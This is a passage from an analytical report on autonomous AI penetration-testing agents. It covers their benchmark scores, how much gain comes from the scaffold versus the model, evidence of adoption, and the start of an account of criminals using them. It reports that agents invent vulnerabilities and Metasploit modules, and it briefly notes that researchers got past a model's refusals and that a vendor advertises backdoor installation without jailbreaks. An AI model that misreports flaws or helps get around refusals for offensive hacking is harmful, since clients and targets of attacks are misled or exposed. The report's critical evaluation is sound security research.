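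D-CIPHER is not one of the tools practitioners publish, so these percentages do not apply directly to Shannon or PentAGI. But most of those tools' scores are also based on flags, and Cyber-AutoAgent's six withdrawn cases show that the same problem affects them.

### Repeated runs and missing measurements

Hack The Box's *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026) repeated each test to account for the kind of variation between identical runs seen on the XBOW benchmark. Ten models attempted each of ten web challenges ten times, for 1,000 runs in all. Every run used the same agent and prompts, started on a fresh copy of the target and had a limit of 100 turns.

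Most models succeeded nearly every time on the easiest challenges, and eight of the ten never solved a hard one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one hard challenge in one of ten runs, which a best-of-ten score would count as a full success. Hack The Box says it analysed consistency, but the article does not give the spread of results for each model.

Even ten runs give only a rough estimate. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each run, it will succeed between three and seven times in about 89% of ten-run tests. Two equally good agents could easily score 40% and 60%. Most of the tools' own scores come from fewer than ten attempts per challenge.

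Research papers often leave out the details needed to judge such differences. Milner and colleagues cite a 2025 review of prototype hacking agents by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, who have built such agents. The review found that most papers reported little beyond success counts, and that their test systems and experimental designs varied too much for comparison. Happe and Cito called for baselines, such as the same model without the new scaffold, more detailed measures, and closer study of what agents do.

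### False alarms

Flag counts leave out false alarms (false positives), and wrong answers usually carry no penalty. The Dragos contest, for example, did not penalize incorrect flags. In real use, someone has to investigate every report.

Even a low rate of false reports can cause a lot of work, because most parts of a real system are sound. Suppose a tool tests 1,000 web pages, ten of which have a flaw. It finds nine of the ten, but also reports flaws in 5% of the 990 sound pages. The owner receives about 59 reports, of which about 50 are wrong. The same tool would score 90% on a benchmark containing only the ten flawed pages.

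Several developers have responded by requiring proof. Keygraph designed Shannon to leave out any flaw it cannot exploit, and Strix's makers promise a working demonstration with each finding. The maintained PentestGPT agent has a rule about quoting real output, which has a similar aim. These rules should remove many false alarms, especially those a model produces from a program's version number or suspicious code.

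The rules also have drawbacks. A tool that reports only what it can exploit will omit real flaws that a more skilled attacker could use, so a short report might mean either that the system is sound or that the agent is weak. The tool also has to recognise when an attack has succeeded. A customer's website has no flag to check, so the model that made the attack may also decide whether it worked. Testers would need to run the tools on sound systems too, such as patched copies of the same applications, to measure the remaining errors.

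### Practice targets and real networks

An agent has good reason to keep trying when it knows that a practice target can be broken into. Real systems offer no such assurance, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the Dragos contest, so a tester on a real network has to decide when to stop. The researchers add that CTF challenges are static puzzles in which mistakes have no serious consequences, while real opponents adapt.

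According to He and colleagues, every agent tested in PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, scored zero on tasks where the target was protected by a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. They also conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in the real world. PACEbench predates the newest models, which may score above zero on the firewall tasks.

Some evidence from real equipment comes from CAI's maker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe using the tool on Ecoforest heat pumps, where it found exposed password files, cracked the passwords and showed that an attacker could change the heating settings remotely. They write that it did this without human intervention, but they call the assessment "semi-autonomous" in a screenshot caption. The case shows that CAI can find serious flaws outside a practice machine, but it gives no success rate because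 they do not report how many other real systems they tested or how often CAI found nothing.

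## Did the tools improve, or the models inside them?

Both improved, but published scores rarely show how much each contributed. Switching a tool to a newer model without changing its scaffold usually raises its score. But scaffolds running the same model also differ widely in score, and some elaborate ones do worse than a general coding assistant with a short prompt.

If a higher score comes from a better model, anyone can get the same gain by connecting that model to a free tool, and rerunning an old tool on each new model is a reasonable way to track AI's hacking ability. If it comes from a better scaffold, hacking ability can rise between model releases, and a laboratory that tests its model with a poor scaffold will underestimate what others can do with it.

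### Old tools, newer models

In February 2026 Deng and colleagues published a direct test, running five existing open tools with several models. The tools were the 2023 PentestGPT; AutoPT, a single agent; PentestAgent and VulnBot, which each divide the work among several agents; and Cochise, built to attack company networks. In a later round they dropped Cochise as too specialised, added PentestGPT v2 and used newer models. The paper's "PentestGPT v1.0" is the 2023 design, not the autonomous version 1.0 of December 2025.

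The table gives the percentage of XBOW challenges each tool solved. In *thinking* mode, a model reasons at greater length before it acts.

| Tool | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, thinking | Claude Opus 4.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, 2023 design | 27 | 42 | 53 | 54 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 50 | 51 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 61 | 60 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 56 | 58 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | – | – |
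| PentestGPT v2 | – | – | 85 | 91 |

The 2023 PentestGPT nearly doubled its score, from 27% to 53%, with the same scaffold. The comparison is not exact, because the first two columns are best-of-three scores and the paper labels the last two as means. That label may be wrong, since the text describes the 91% and one of the 61% scores as best-of-three and gives means two points lower. A two-point difference would not change the overall pattern. The thinking mode made a larger difference, as PentestGPT without it scored 45% on GPT-5.2, only three points more than on GPT-5.

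Deng and colleagues also report that better models narrowed the gap between tools. The best tool solved 44% more challenges than the worst with GPT-4o, but only 22.5% more with GPT-5. They conclude that the older scaffolds mostly made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. The narrowing seems modest, though, because the gap in percentage points shrank only from 12 to 9. It did not continue in the later round, where the best and worst of the four tools were 11 points apart on GPT-5.2 in thinking mode.

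With GPT-4o, the five tools each took full control of four to six of the 13 machines in the PentestGPT benchmark. With GPT-5, four of the tools took control of seven or eight, which the paper presents as another case of the gap between tools narrowing. But Cochise took control of four with every model, so the gap across all five tools widened from two machines to four. From Cochise's results on this benchmark alone, a researcher would have concluded that the models were not improving.

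The hardest test was Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice network of five Windows servers. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access across an organisation. Attackers have to use what they find on one machine to reach the next. Cochise took over one server with GPT-4o and two with GPT-5. The other tools took over none with GPT-4o and one each with GPT-5.

Research on coding agents shows a similar pattern. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, scores with GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Scores with Claude Opus ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even across two versions (4 and 4.5).

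### A new scaffold on the same models

The same study by Deng and colleagues contains some of the best evidence that scaffolds matter. With Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode, PentestGPT v2 reached 91% on the XBOW benchmark, while the older scaffolds reached 51% to 60%. That lead of at least 31 points is larger than the 26 points the 2023 PentestGPT gained from moving to GPT-5.2. PentestGPT v2 also compromised 12 of the 13 machines and four of the five GOAD servers, while the older tools compromised at most nine machines and two servers.

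The researchers examined 200 failed runs of the five older tools to explain such differences. They attributed 42% of the failures to *capability gaps*, in which the agent chose a sensible attack but could not carry it out. For example, it might correctly suspect that a website was vulnerable to SQL injection but lack sqlmap or use the wrong settings. They attributed the other 58% to *complexity barriers*, in which the agent had the tools and knowledge it needed but managed the attack badly, for example by forgetting a password it had found.

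Capability gaps caused most failures on XBOW, where an attack typically takes one to three steps, while complexity barriers caused 79% of failures on GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten. Giving the 2023 PentestGPT better documentation for its tools raised its XBOW score from 27% to 38%. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 without adding the documentation raised the score to 42%, perhaps because the newer model had already learned much of what the documentation contained.

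Deng and colleagues argue that complexity barriers are largely independent of the model, so they built v2 to estimate difficulty. Their own results give some reason to doubt that claim. Four of the older tools compromised no GOAD servers with GPT-4o but one each with GPT-5, although their planning methods had not changed.

The researchers then added v2's components one at a time to a simple agent with a shell. All versions used GPT-5.2 in thinking mode.

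| Version | XBOW challenges solved | Machines taken (of 13) | GOAD servers taken (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and simple prompt | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty-based planning | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer, which includes checked commands and a library of security documentation, produced the largest gain on XBOW but none on GOAD. This fits the explanation of the two kinds of failure. Each row of the table includes the additions above it, so the table does not show what the planner or the memory would have achieved alone.

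The first row also suggests that the 2023 scaffold added little to GPT-5.2. The simple agent solved 54% of the XBOW challenges and the 2023 PentestGPT solved 53%, and each compromised eight machines. PentestGPT's task tree and three modules had helped GPT-4 a great deal in the original tests, but they gave GPT-5.2 no visible advantage over a shell.

With GPT-5, the general coding assistant Codex solved 67% of the XBOW challenges in a single pass, while none of the five older tools exceeded 49% in three attempts. Outperforming the older tools is therefore a weak test of v2. Deng and colleagues built v2, so they had an interest in the outcome, and they ran the competing tools with default settings. They acknowledge that the tools' own developers might have got better results.

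Cochise's developers, Happe and Cito, reported better results in *Cochise* (2026). They tested a 630-line version on GOAD, starting from a Linux machine inside the network. With Gemini 3 Flash, it took control of all three of the network's domains in three of five runs. A *domain* is a group of machines and accounts under common administration, and whoever controls it can normally control every machine in it. In the study by Deng and colleagues, Cochise took only two of the five servers with the same model. Both results could be correct, since the researchers may have used different versions, instructions and time limits. But v2's lead over Cochise on GOAD may owe as much to the test conditions as to its planner.

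Happe and Cito attribute the attacking ability to the models because their scaffold, Cochise, is so small. Claude Opus 4.7 also took over the whole network in three of five runs, at about 12 times the hourly cost. But mini-SWE-agent, an even simpler coding agent they tried, broke into a machine and got no further through the network. Cochise, by contrast, has a planner that keeps a task tree modelled on the one in the 2023 PentestGPT. Some of that design apparently still helped with long attacks, even if it no longer helped with short ones.

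PentestGPT v2 also attempted 13 newly released machines in a Hack The Box season that ran from May to August 2025. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it solved ten and finished in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two rated "insane", the highest difficulty. Because the machines were new, the model was less likely to have seen solutions in its training data, but Deng and colleagues do not report results for another scaffold using the same model.

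### Scaffolds that get in the way

Developers disagree about where their own gains came from. westonbrown credits architecture for Cyber-AutoAgent's rise from 46% to 74%, but the model changed at the same time. In the same analysis, westonbrown also lists a higher step limit among the reasons for success, so at least the architecture, the model and the step limit had changed.

pwnkit's developers came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that most of the machinery they added made no difference to the number of flags. The agent ignored an option to delegate work to other agents, and a 770-line guide to vulnerabilities produced no extra flags. Planning prompts made the agent more consistent, and reminders to reconsider its approach reduced repetition, but neither solved any new challenges. Their advice is that "the framework should get out of the model's way", and they now use three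 tools and a 25-line prompt.

The developers say the model sets the limit on a tool's performance, but their own figures show that a scaffold can keep a tool well below that limit. Replacing specialised web functions with a plain shell gained 15 flags, and fixing two bugs gained seven more. One of the bugs had sent the model's earlier replies back in the wrong format, which made the agent crash after its third turn.

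The gain from a plain shell seems to contradict the result for v2, whose structured tool layer added 14 points. This may be because v2's layer gives the model access to established programs such as sqlmap and checks its commands, whereas pwnkit's web functions may have limited what the model could try. Knowing only that one scaffold has more tools than another is not enough to predict which will do better.

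A larger comparison found that some scaffolds helped performance and others hurt it. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open tools on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. Each tool attempted 22 XBOW challenges twice, with harder challenges worth more points and a maximum score of 130. Scores ranged from 18, for an automated adaptation of the 2023 PentestGPT, to 88. CyberStrikeAI scored 55. Because every tool used the same model, the differences came from the scaffolds and from chance.

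Peng and colleagues also tested two general coding assistants, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with short prompts and a terminal. Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code scored 69, and each beat nine of the 13 specialised tools. One of the tools they beat, Tinyctfer, scored 68 even though it is built on Claude Code. It required the model to write a Python script for each test instead of typing a command. On one challenge, Tinyctfer recorded only that an attack had been blocked, while plain Claude Code kept the full response, including which characters the website had rejected.

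Added knowledge could also mislead an agent. Removing the reference library from a tool called Cruiser raised its score from 42 to 57. The agent had relied too heavily on the library's example passwords when trying to log in. Without them, it found the right username and password by experimenting. Small differences in this study mean little because each challenge had only two attempts, but the researchers' review of the logs supports this explanation.

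They then tried other models in two of the strongest tools.

| Tool | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 106 | 84 | 74 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 99 | 94 | 55 |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved both tools and GPT-5.2 made both worse, although GPT-5.2 does well on general benchmarks. XBow-Competition did worse partly because it ends the test when a reply contains no tool call, and GPT-5.2 sometimes gave such a reply after about 20 of the 100 permitted rounds. A lower score after a change of model can therefore result from a scaffold rule that suited the old model better.

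Some additions clearly help. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that succeeded in 38 of 70 runs without two of its components and in 59 with both. One component corrects invalid commands. Of 53 calls to Metasploit during these tests, 16 were for modules the model had made up, and this component fixed ten of them. The other prevents redundant actions, and on one target it cut the average number of rounds in one stage of the attack from 52 to three. Both components address specific, observed errors, which may be why they helped more than pwnkit's general guide to vulnerabilities.

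### Two generations of PentestGPT

In September 2026, Lovelace and colleagues at the University of Virginia compared the 2023 design of PentestGPT with the newer autonomous agent. The old design used Kimi K2.5, and the new agent used Claude Opus 4.8. A person ran the old design's commands but could not correct them or change the plan.

Both attacked three public practice machines. Metasploitable 2 has many separate flaws and is the easiest. Bob and Tr0ll each require a chain of steps, which the researchers divided into 14 sub-tasks.

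| Machine | 2023 design with Kimi K2.5 | New agent with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved in 5 of 5 trials | Solved in 3 of 3 trials |
| Bob | Not solved in 1 trial; 7 of 14 sub-tasks | Solved in 3 of 3 trials |
| Tr0ll | Not solved in 2 trials; 9 and 7 of 14 sub-tasks | Solved in 3 of 3 trials |

The new agent was also faster. On Bob, it averaged 27 minutes from start to finish and cost about $6, while the old system spent 156 minutes on the model's reasoning alone. Lovelace and colleagues were more concerned by the old system's partial success, because it ran on a freely available model, so no provider could refuse its requests.

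They also tested whether better memory would help by giving both systems written notes on which parts of the target the agent had already examined, to help the planner choose the next task. The notes did not improve outcomes, but the experiment had little chance of showing a benefit. The new agent already solved every machine without them, and it never repeated a task with the same objective, which was the problem the notes were meant to prevent. On Tr0ll, the average number of planning decisions fell from 9.0 to 6.3 with the notes, but the researchers say this may be due to chance, since each condition had three trials and there was no repeated work to avoid.

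They tested notes in the old system only on Metasploitable 2, which it also solved every time. There the notes nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per cycle, from 99 to 287 seconds, because updating them required an extra call to the model. These results are consistent with the gain from memory in v2, because Deng and colleagues added that memory to an agent that dropped old text as its conversation grew, whereas the new PentestGPT agent already stored its findings in a database.

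The old system's failures suggest that planning was a bigger problem than memory. In one Tr0ll trial, the agent found a file whose name was the password it needed, but it tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten cycles guessing passwords. In the other, it found a web address hidden in a program but mistook it for a location in the computer's memory. Memory was also a problem in that trial, because the agent had earlier repeated work as though it had forgotten the results, but it stalled because it misread a finding it still had.

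The study cannot show whether the model or the scaffold caused the improvement, because both changed, along with the memory and the human role. Kimi ran only in the old design and Claude only in the new one. Running each model in both designs would help separate the effects, and Lovelace and colleagues propose testing several models in the new agent. These tests would also need unpublished machines, since solutions to all three machines in the study are public and either model may have learned them.

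Other evidence suggests the old scaffold was part of the problem. With Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode, Deng and colleagues' v2 compromised 12 of the 13 benchmark machines, compared with seven for the 2023 design. pwnkit's developers report that Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5.4 in their tool at a sixth of the cost. Kimi might therefore have done better in a newer scaffold, though neither comparison used the same agent and machines as the Virginia study.

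### Why five machines instead of eight?

The 2026 rerun by Deng and colleagues also casts doubt on comparison with the original PentestGPT results. In the rerun, the 2023 design compromised five of the 13 benchmark machines with GPT-4o, whereas the original paper reported eight with the older GPT-4. The 2026 paper does not explain the difference.

Part of the difference between the two results may come from the number of attempts, since the original test allowed five per machine and the rerun allowed three. Chance could explain some of the rest, because Deng and colleagues found in the later round of their study that results on these machines varied by about one machine between trials.

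Human help is another likely reason. Happe and Cito note in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) that PentestGPT's original operators were allowed to correct errors in a command's settings. The 2026 paper does not describe who or what carried out the commands, but its later round included more than 2,000 runs of the 2023 design, so the researchers probably automated the operator's role. Without a skilled person to correct commands, a small error could end an attack.

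The machines may also have changed. The original benchmark had two hard machines. The 2026 paper says that v2 solved both hard ones, Joker and Falafel, but it also describes v2's one failure, PlayerTwo, as hard, so either the selection or the ratings must have changed. Deng and colleagues originally developed the prompts for GPT-4, so the prompts may also have suited GPT-4o less well.

In the rerun, the 2023 design compromised five machines with an older model and eight with GPT-5.2 in thinking mode. This comparison is the better guide to the models' effect, because the same researchers tested the old and new models without changing the scaffold. The 2023 paper also reported eight machines, so comparing the two papers directly would suggest that more than two years of better models had brought no progress.

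## How many security practitioners use them?

Public figures don't reliably show how many security practitioners use these tools. In autumn 2026 five of the best-known tools together had almost 180,000 GitHub stars, but people can star a project without using it. Download counts are closer to real use, though they include automated traffic. Two surveys from 2026 show that many security teams now use AI when they test systems, but the published results don't separate these tools from ChatGPT. The most prominent claim of professional use, that HackerOne based a product on a CAI design, comes from CAI's maker.

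### Stars and forks

Most open-source developers publish their code on GitHub, a website where users can *star* a project to show appreciation or bookmark it, without downloading or running anything. They can also *fork* it, which makes their own copy of the code. Forking suggests more interest, but some people fork a project only to study it.

PentestGPT's developers first reported about 4,700 GitHub stars, and Deng and colleagues later reported over 6,500. The count had reached 8,233 by May 2025 (Ecosyste.ms), 14,100 by June 2026 (DEV.co) and 16,500 by 22 November 2026 (Star History). It grew by an average of about 100 stars a week in each of the last two intervals.

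The same site's *usestrix/strix*, *KeygraphHQ/shannon*, *vxcontrol/pentagi* and *aliasrobotics/cai* give figures for four newer tools.

| Tool | On GitHub since | Count taken in 2026 | Stars | Forks | New stars that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strix | August 2025 | 12 November | 75,100 | 8,500 | 1,300 |
| Shannon | September 2025 | 1 November | 50,800 | 5,900 | 1,400 |
| PentAGI | January 2025 | 12 October | 26,500 | 3,700 | 251 |
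| PentestGPT | February 2023 | 22 November | 16,500 | 2,900 | 138 |
| CAI | March 2025 | 4 November | 9,800 | 1,500 | 9 |

Strix has four and a half times as many stars as PentestGPT, though it is two and a half years younger. Publicity probably explains much of the difference. GitHub publishes daily lists of trending projects, which bring those projects more visitors, some of whom add stars. Strix has appeared on the lists on 40 days, reaching first place overall in November 2025 and again in July 2026. PentestGPT reached second place on 22 December 2025, around the release of version 1.0.

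The totals are also a poor measure of current interest, because most people never remove a star. PentestGPT's count includes people who starred the 2023 assistant and may never have tried the agents that replaced it. CAI had 9,800 stars but gained only nine in the week of the count.

Deng and colleagues, who developed PentestGPT, describe its 6,500 GitHub stars as "demonstrating strong industry adoption". They also say testers have used it successfully in real-world work, but they name no users and still call it a research prototype.

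Some GitHub stars are also bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that star a single project and then do almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same projects within a short period. It found 6.0 million suspect stars, about 2% of all the stars in the data, across 18,617 projects that each had at least 50 of them.

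Most of the suspect stars promoted short-lived projects that contained malware. Most of the rest promoted a few other kinds of projects, including AI and language-model software. Buying stars attracted real attention for less than two months and harmed a project's popularity after that. He, Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which stars correlated only moderately with actual use, so even a count of genuine stars is a poor measure of adoption.

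Their data end before Strix, Shannon, PentAGI and CAI appeared on GitHub, so they can't show whether those projects' stars are genuine. Checking may now be harder, because in 2026 GitHub restricted the list of people who starred a project to the project's administrators and collaborators, to protect users' privacy. GitHub's *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026) describes a replacement that shows outsiders the number of stars over time but not which accounts gave them. Outsiders could still spot a sudden jump, but both of the researchers' tests depend on what individual accounts did.

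### Downloads and Kali Linux

Developers distribute many Python programs through the Python Package Index (PyPI), which records downloads. pepy.tech's *strix-agent* lists 320,642 downloads of Strix by autumn 2026, including 46,511 in the previous 30 days. pepy.tech's *cai-framework* lists 92,831 downloads of CAI by October 2026, including 2,516 in the previous 30 days.

Stars alone give a misleading picture of the gap between CAI and Strix. CAI had about nine downloads for every star and Strix about four, and Strix's lead over CAI was much larger in monthly downloads than in total stars.

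Neither count shows how many people use a tool, because both include downloads from continuous integration, in which a company's servers reinstall software automatically each time a developer changes some code. One team could account for hundreds of downloads this way. According to PyPI Stats, some organisations also keep *mirrors*, complete copies of the index, which download every new version of every package. A project that releases updates often will therefore get more downloads even if nobody runs it.

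CAI's download figures may include automated traffic. Alias Robotics had released no new version on PyPI since December 2025, yet seven older versions each had between 213 and 326 downloads over the last quarter. People installing a tool usually take the latest version, so such an even spread looks more like automated downloading.

PyPI download counts can also miss users. In May 2025, PentestGPT's instructions were to install it directly from GitHub, and PyPI does not count those installs. PentAGI and Shannon are written mainly in languages other than Python, so their users would not normally install them from PyPI.

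Another sign of acceptance is inclusion in Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers that comes with many security programs. Its maintainers have added several AI tools since 2025. Version 2025.3 added Gemini CLI, Google's general AI agent for the command line (Kali Linux, 2025), and version 2025.4 added HexStrike AI. *8 new tools in Kali Linux 2026.1* (Positive Technologies, 2026) reports that version 2025.3 also added an MCP server that gives a model access to all the tools in the operating system, and that the March 2026 release added one for Metasploit. *Kali Linux gets a second update and boy does it need* (PC Perspective, 2026) lists shell-gpt, another general command-line assistant, among the additions in version 2026.2.

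A tool's inclusion in Kali shows that people who know the profession thought it worth packaging. But Kali's maintainers put these tools in an online repository, and users choose which ones to install, so inclusion does not measure how many testers use them.

All five additions are either general assistants or servers that connect an assistant to existing security programs. Testers who use them may get much of what PentestGPT or Strix offers without installing a dedicated agent. In a survey, these testers would probably say they use Gemini or Claude.

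### Fifty thousand professionals?

CAI's developers make the largest claim about users. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues write that over 50,000 security professionals have adopted the tool. They repeat the figure in their conclusion, and both times also cite more than 5,000 GitHub stars. They do not explain where the 50,000 figure came from or what they mean by "adopted".

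The figure of 50,000 users may have come from downloads, in which case it is almost certainly too high. The package had 92,831 downloads by October 2026, fewer than two per claimed user, and that total includes automated traffic and people who installed several versions. The total was presumably lower when the researchers wrote the paper, since CAI had nearly twice as many stars by November 2026. Some people may have installed CAI directly from GitHub, so the download count does not rule out 50,000 users. But neither stars nor downloads could show that the users were security professionals.

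CAI's project description, as reproduced in Daily AI News' *aliasrobotics/cai*, gives a lower figure of "thousands of individual users and hundreds of organizations". If CAI had 50,000 confirmed users, its developers would more naturally claim tens of thousands.

PentestGPT's developers may have better information, because the tool now sends anonymous usage data by default to a project on Langfuse, a service for monitoring AI applications. In May 2025 it shared logs only if the user opted in. According to Help Net Security, the data includes the type of target, how long the session lasted, whether it finished, which programs ran and whether the agent found a flag. The tool does not send command output, passwords or the flags themselves, and users can turn the reporting off.

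The number of PentestGPT sessions would be much better evidence of use than GitHub stars, and the type of target in each session might help to separate practice exercises from penetration tests. Help Net Security and DEV.co describe what data PentestGPT collects but give no totals. Any published figure would probably understate professional use, because testers with confidential clients have the strongest reason to opt out of data collection.

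### What surveys measure

Surveys of practitioners mostly measure the use of AI in general. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training company. In that survey, 61% said they used AI in red-team work, in which testers imitate real attackers, up from 33% in 2025.

The sample favours organisations already interested in AI. Bromiley writes that every respondent's organisation was using AI or planning to, although the report also gives the share with no such plans as 4%. Penetration testers are not among the four most common roles, the least common of which made up 10% of the sample, so many respondents were probably describing their colleagues' work. The rise since 2025 is based on only two samples, since the SANS Institute (2026) says the survey is in its second year.

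The benefit respondents named most often was help turning findings into remediation steps. A tester can get that help by pasting notes into a chatbot, so using AI in red-team work does not necessarily mean letting an agent attack anything.

In a separate question, respondents reported which AI tools their organisation used for cybersecurity of any kind. Microsoft Copilot led with 53%, followed by ChatGPT with 42%, and 32% chose "open-source AI tools". That last category could include a free language model that sorts log files, as well as Strix or PentestGPT. If respondents understood it this way, at most about a third of their organisations used any of the tools discussed here, and the true share could be far lower.

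Backslash Security sponsored the report. SANS has an interest too, since it sells training in these skills and the survey's designer wrote its course on offensive AI.

Pentest-Tools.com's *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) asked a smaller group more detailed questions. The company surveyed 158 security practitioners online over two days in June 2026 and accepted only people who already used AI tools to find or confirm vulnerabilities. The survey therefore shows what these people use AI for, but it can't show how common such use is.

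| Task | Respondents using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Scanning and discovering vulnerabilities | 74.1% |
| Writing reports | 69% |
| Documenting and tracking findings | 66.5% |
| Improving descriptions and advice on fixes | 52.5% |
| Exploitation and combining attacks | 36.7% |
| Checking that fixes worked | 34.8% |
| Post-exploitation | 25.3% |

The row for exploitation is the most relevant because these tools differ from ordinary chatbots mainly in being able to carry out attacks. It represents about 58 people, some of whom may only have asked a chatbot to explain an exploit or used a commercial product. Most of the sample, though committed users of AI, did not use it for exploitation, the part of the job these tools were built to automate. Only 18% of the sample, or about 28 people, were penetration testers or red teamers.

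Pentest-Tools.com sells testing software and has a commercial interest in the survey's main message, that teams need better ways to validate what AI finds. In the survey, 63% of practitioners named false positives as an important factor when choosing a product and 47% named cost, and some presumably named both. The company misstates this result in a headline, which says that 63% rank the false-positive rate above cost.

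The research company Omdia ran a third survey, of 400 security professionals, for Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. According to Business Wire, 60% expected analysts to move from carrying out offensive tasks to supervising automated ones, and 94% of organisations thought it important to keep people involved. These answers do not show how many analysts had already made the change.

### Named users

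Accounts from named organisations could be stronger evidence than any of these counts. Alias Robotics claims that top engineers at HackerOne, a large bug bounty platform, use CAI to explore new designs. It also claims that CAI's Retester agent "directly inspired" HackerOne's Deduplication Agent, which processes vulnerability reports on a very large scale.

In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins lists CAI among the notable developments of the period and encourages researchers to build their own hacking agents with it. This supports the claim that HackerOne knew of CAI and recommended it, but not the claim that HackerOne reused the design, because the post mentions neither the Retester nor the Deduplication Agent. Even if HackerOne did reuse the design, it borrowed an idea for sorting incoming reports and did not use CAI to break into anything.

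Alias Robotics also describes a test by engineers from SelfHack AI. Given only a network address and a port, CAI found a known flaw in the website software XWiki, wrote a working exploit and took control in about six minutes. This shows that outsiders tried the tool on a realistic flaw, but Alias Robotics does not say whether they later used it for clients. Several of its other case studies rely on its own model, alias1, or promote the paid edition, so they are weak evidence that practitioners use the free tool.

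Bug bounty programmes are a more independent check because someone outside the project decides whether a report is useful. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave CAI to professionals and non-professionals for a week each and listed what happened to the participants' reports.

| Users | Reports | Accepted for further handling | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | 6 | 1 acknowledged, 1 confirmed | 2 duplicates, 1 informative only, 1 rejected |
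| Professionals | 4 | 3 passed initial review | 1 out of scope |

The researchers conclude that CAI let non-professionals find bugs at rates comparable to experts. The non-professionals submitted more reports, but only a third of theirs were accepted, compared with three-quarters of the professionals'. With only ten reports in total, neither rate is precise. The trial also had no group working without CAI, so it can't show how much the tool helped. It does show that professionals could use CAI on live systems and produce findings that a platform accepted.

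### What holds practitioners back

The most common complaint in the Pentest-Tools.com survey was false positives or invented flaws and exploits, which 51 of 156 respondents named as their biggest frustration with AI testing tools. One said that a tool produced 300 findings, and that two days of checking showed 250 of them were worthless. The respondent wrote, "I did more manual work than before."

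That is an extreme case. Among the 147 people who had used AI to generate findings, 26.5% said that more than a quarter of the findings needed significant manual checking. Another 61.2% put the share between 5% and 25%. That much checking could still be worthwhile if the tool found flaws that a person would have missed. The burden also depends on the team. Only 20.3% of respondents already had a way to handle more than 500 possible vulnerabilities from one test, and the figure was 4% among teams that ran fewer than five tests a month.

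The people who receive the reports have the same problem. Prins writes that HackerOne was seeing more invented vulnerabilities that were hard to tell from real ones, and argues that builders of hacking agents need strong methods of validation. Over half of the Pentest-Tools.com respondents wanted a product to provide proof of exploitation, as Shannon and Strix are designed to do. But a tool can only prove a flaw that it detects. Respondents said that AI struggles most with business logic flaws, such as a single-use discount that a customer can use twice. Nothing in the application looks broken in such a case, so the tester has to know what its owner intended.

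In the SANS survey, 52% named preventing automated attacks from doing real harm in production as a challenge for red teams, making it the most common answer. Bromiley points out that a human tester hesitates before a destructive action, but someone has to define in advance when an automated process should stop. This is a particular problem for tools that leave containment to the user, such as the maintained PentestGPT agent.

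Some bug bounty programmes restrict "automated testing", which could exclude an AI agent even when it works well and finds the same flaw as a person. Prins advises companies to rewrite such rules and judge reports by their quality. HackerOne had reason to favour this change because it was developing AI products to check the resulting reports.

Client confidentiality is harder to settle by changing the rules. When choosing a product, 39% of the Pentest-Tools.com respondents considered where it stores vulnerability data and who receives it. Even with PentestGPT's usage reports turned off, the tool still has to send command output to the underlying model. If that model runs on a laboratory's servers, details of the client's weaknesses go there too. A tester can avoid this by running a model locally, which PentestGPT's older interactive design allows, but the models that fit on ordinary hardware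 are usually weaker. Many organisations have no rules for such cases; in the SANS survey, 39% said their use of generative AI for security work was informal, with no policy.

Free software can also be costly or awkward to use. The edition of PentestGPT that Help Net Security reviewed needs working logins for both Claude Code and Codex. A team can't build one Codex login into a standard installation for everyone, because the refresh tokens that renew an expired login work only once. Users also pay for the underlying model, and the bill depends on how long the agent runs. Alias Robotics uses this unpredictability to sell its paid edition, which has a fixed price and no usage limits.

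The company makes a similar pitch about refusals, advertising that alias1 can simulate a full attack, including installing a backdoor, without jailbreaks. The surveys' published results include no figure for how often refusals stop professional work. Lovelace and colleagues were interrupted when using Claude, which shows that the problem is real, but also that an approved researcher can get past it.

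## What did attackers' use of the tools reveal?

In autumn 2026 criminals used several of these free tools against real companies. In the best-documented case, an operator using Cairn apparently broke into about one in twelve of the websites they attacked and spent roughly $50 on model use per break-in. Both figures are rough, and the evidence for most of the break-ins comes from the agents' own records. Security companies and government agencies have also linked CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI to attacks, but they have published too little to show how often those tools succeed.

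### The Cairn campaign

Cairn is a general problem-solving program, and its developer, le1xia0, denies designing it for hacking. According to Snorre Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026), the user sets a starting point and a goal. Agents record their discoveries as "facts" and their planned next steps as "intents". The facts go on a shared board that every agent on the project can read. A person can also add hints to the board.

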